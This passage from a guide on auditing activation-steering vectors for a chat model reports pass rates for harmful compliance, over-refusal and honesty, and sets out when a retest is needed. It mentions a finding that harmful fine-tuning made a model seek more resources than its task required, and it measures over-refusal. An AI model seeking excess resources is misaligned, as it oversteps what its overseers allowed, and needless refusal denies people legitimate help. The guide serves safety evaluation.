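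The team drops the harmlessness vector. Refusal and honesty together pass on all five outcomes, although harmful compliance under attack rises from 7.1% to 9.8%. Because the team chose this pair after seeing the results, it tests the pair again on 1,600 new prompts per outcome, including attacks written against the pair. Harmful compliance is 10.1%, over-refusal 6.0% and honesty 77.1%, and mathematics and coherence hardly change. In 20-turn conversations, honesty falls to 75.3%, just above the pass mark. The pair also passes on every outcome with a second judge, calibrated on its own labelled sample, and with reasoning switched off.

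The team decides to deploy the refusal and honesty vectors together and reject the three-vector stack. The approval covers one version of the model, used as a chat assistant, with these two vectors at these strengths and this layer. Harmful compliance passed by less than a point, so it is the outcome to watch. The team also notes that adding effects in log-odds underestimated over-refusal by 6 points, and that the overlap between the vectors had correctly indicated the problem. The next time two vectors overlap this much, the team will test the pair before building a larger stack that includes them.

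### What triggers a retest

The approval lapses when anything it depends on changes:

- the model's weights, through an update, fine-tuning or conversion to a cheaper numerical format
- any vector, strength, layer or gate, or the order in which the interventions act
- the system prompt, the reasoning setting or the sampling temperature
- the use of the model, such as a new language, longer conversations or work as an agent
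- the attacks in circulation, when a new kind appears that the test didn't include

The first of these can happen without notice if another company hosts the model. Kaplan cites a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A team that steers a model usually controls the weights, but it should still record exactly which version it tested.

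Most retests don't need all eight conditions. The team can run the approved stack and the unsteered model on the original prompts plus some new ones, and return to the full factorial test only if an outcome fails or a new vector is added to the stack. It should run the approved stack twice to see how much the scores vary between runs, and compare each outcome separately. In Kaplan's experiments, harmful fine-tuning shifted particular kinds of behaviour, such as seeking more resources than a task required, which a single overall score would have missed. If the judge has changed since the first audit, the team also has to rescore the old replies with the new judge. Otherwise it can't tell a change in the model from a change in the judge.
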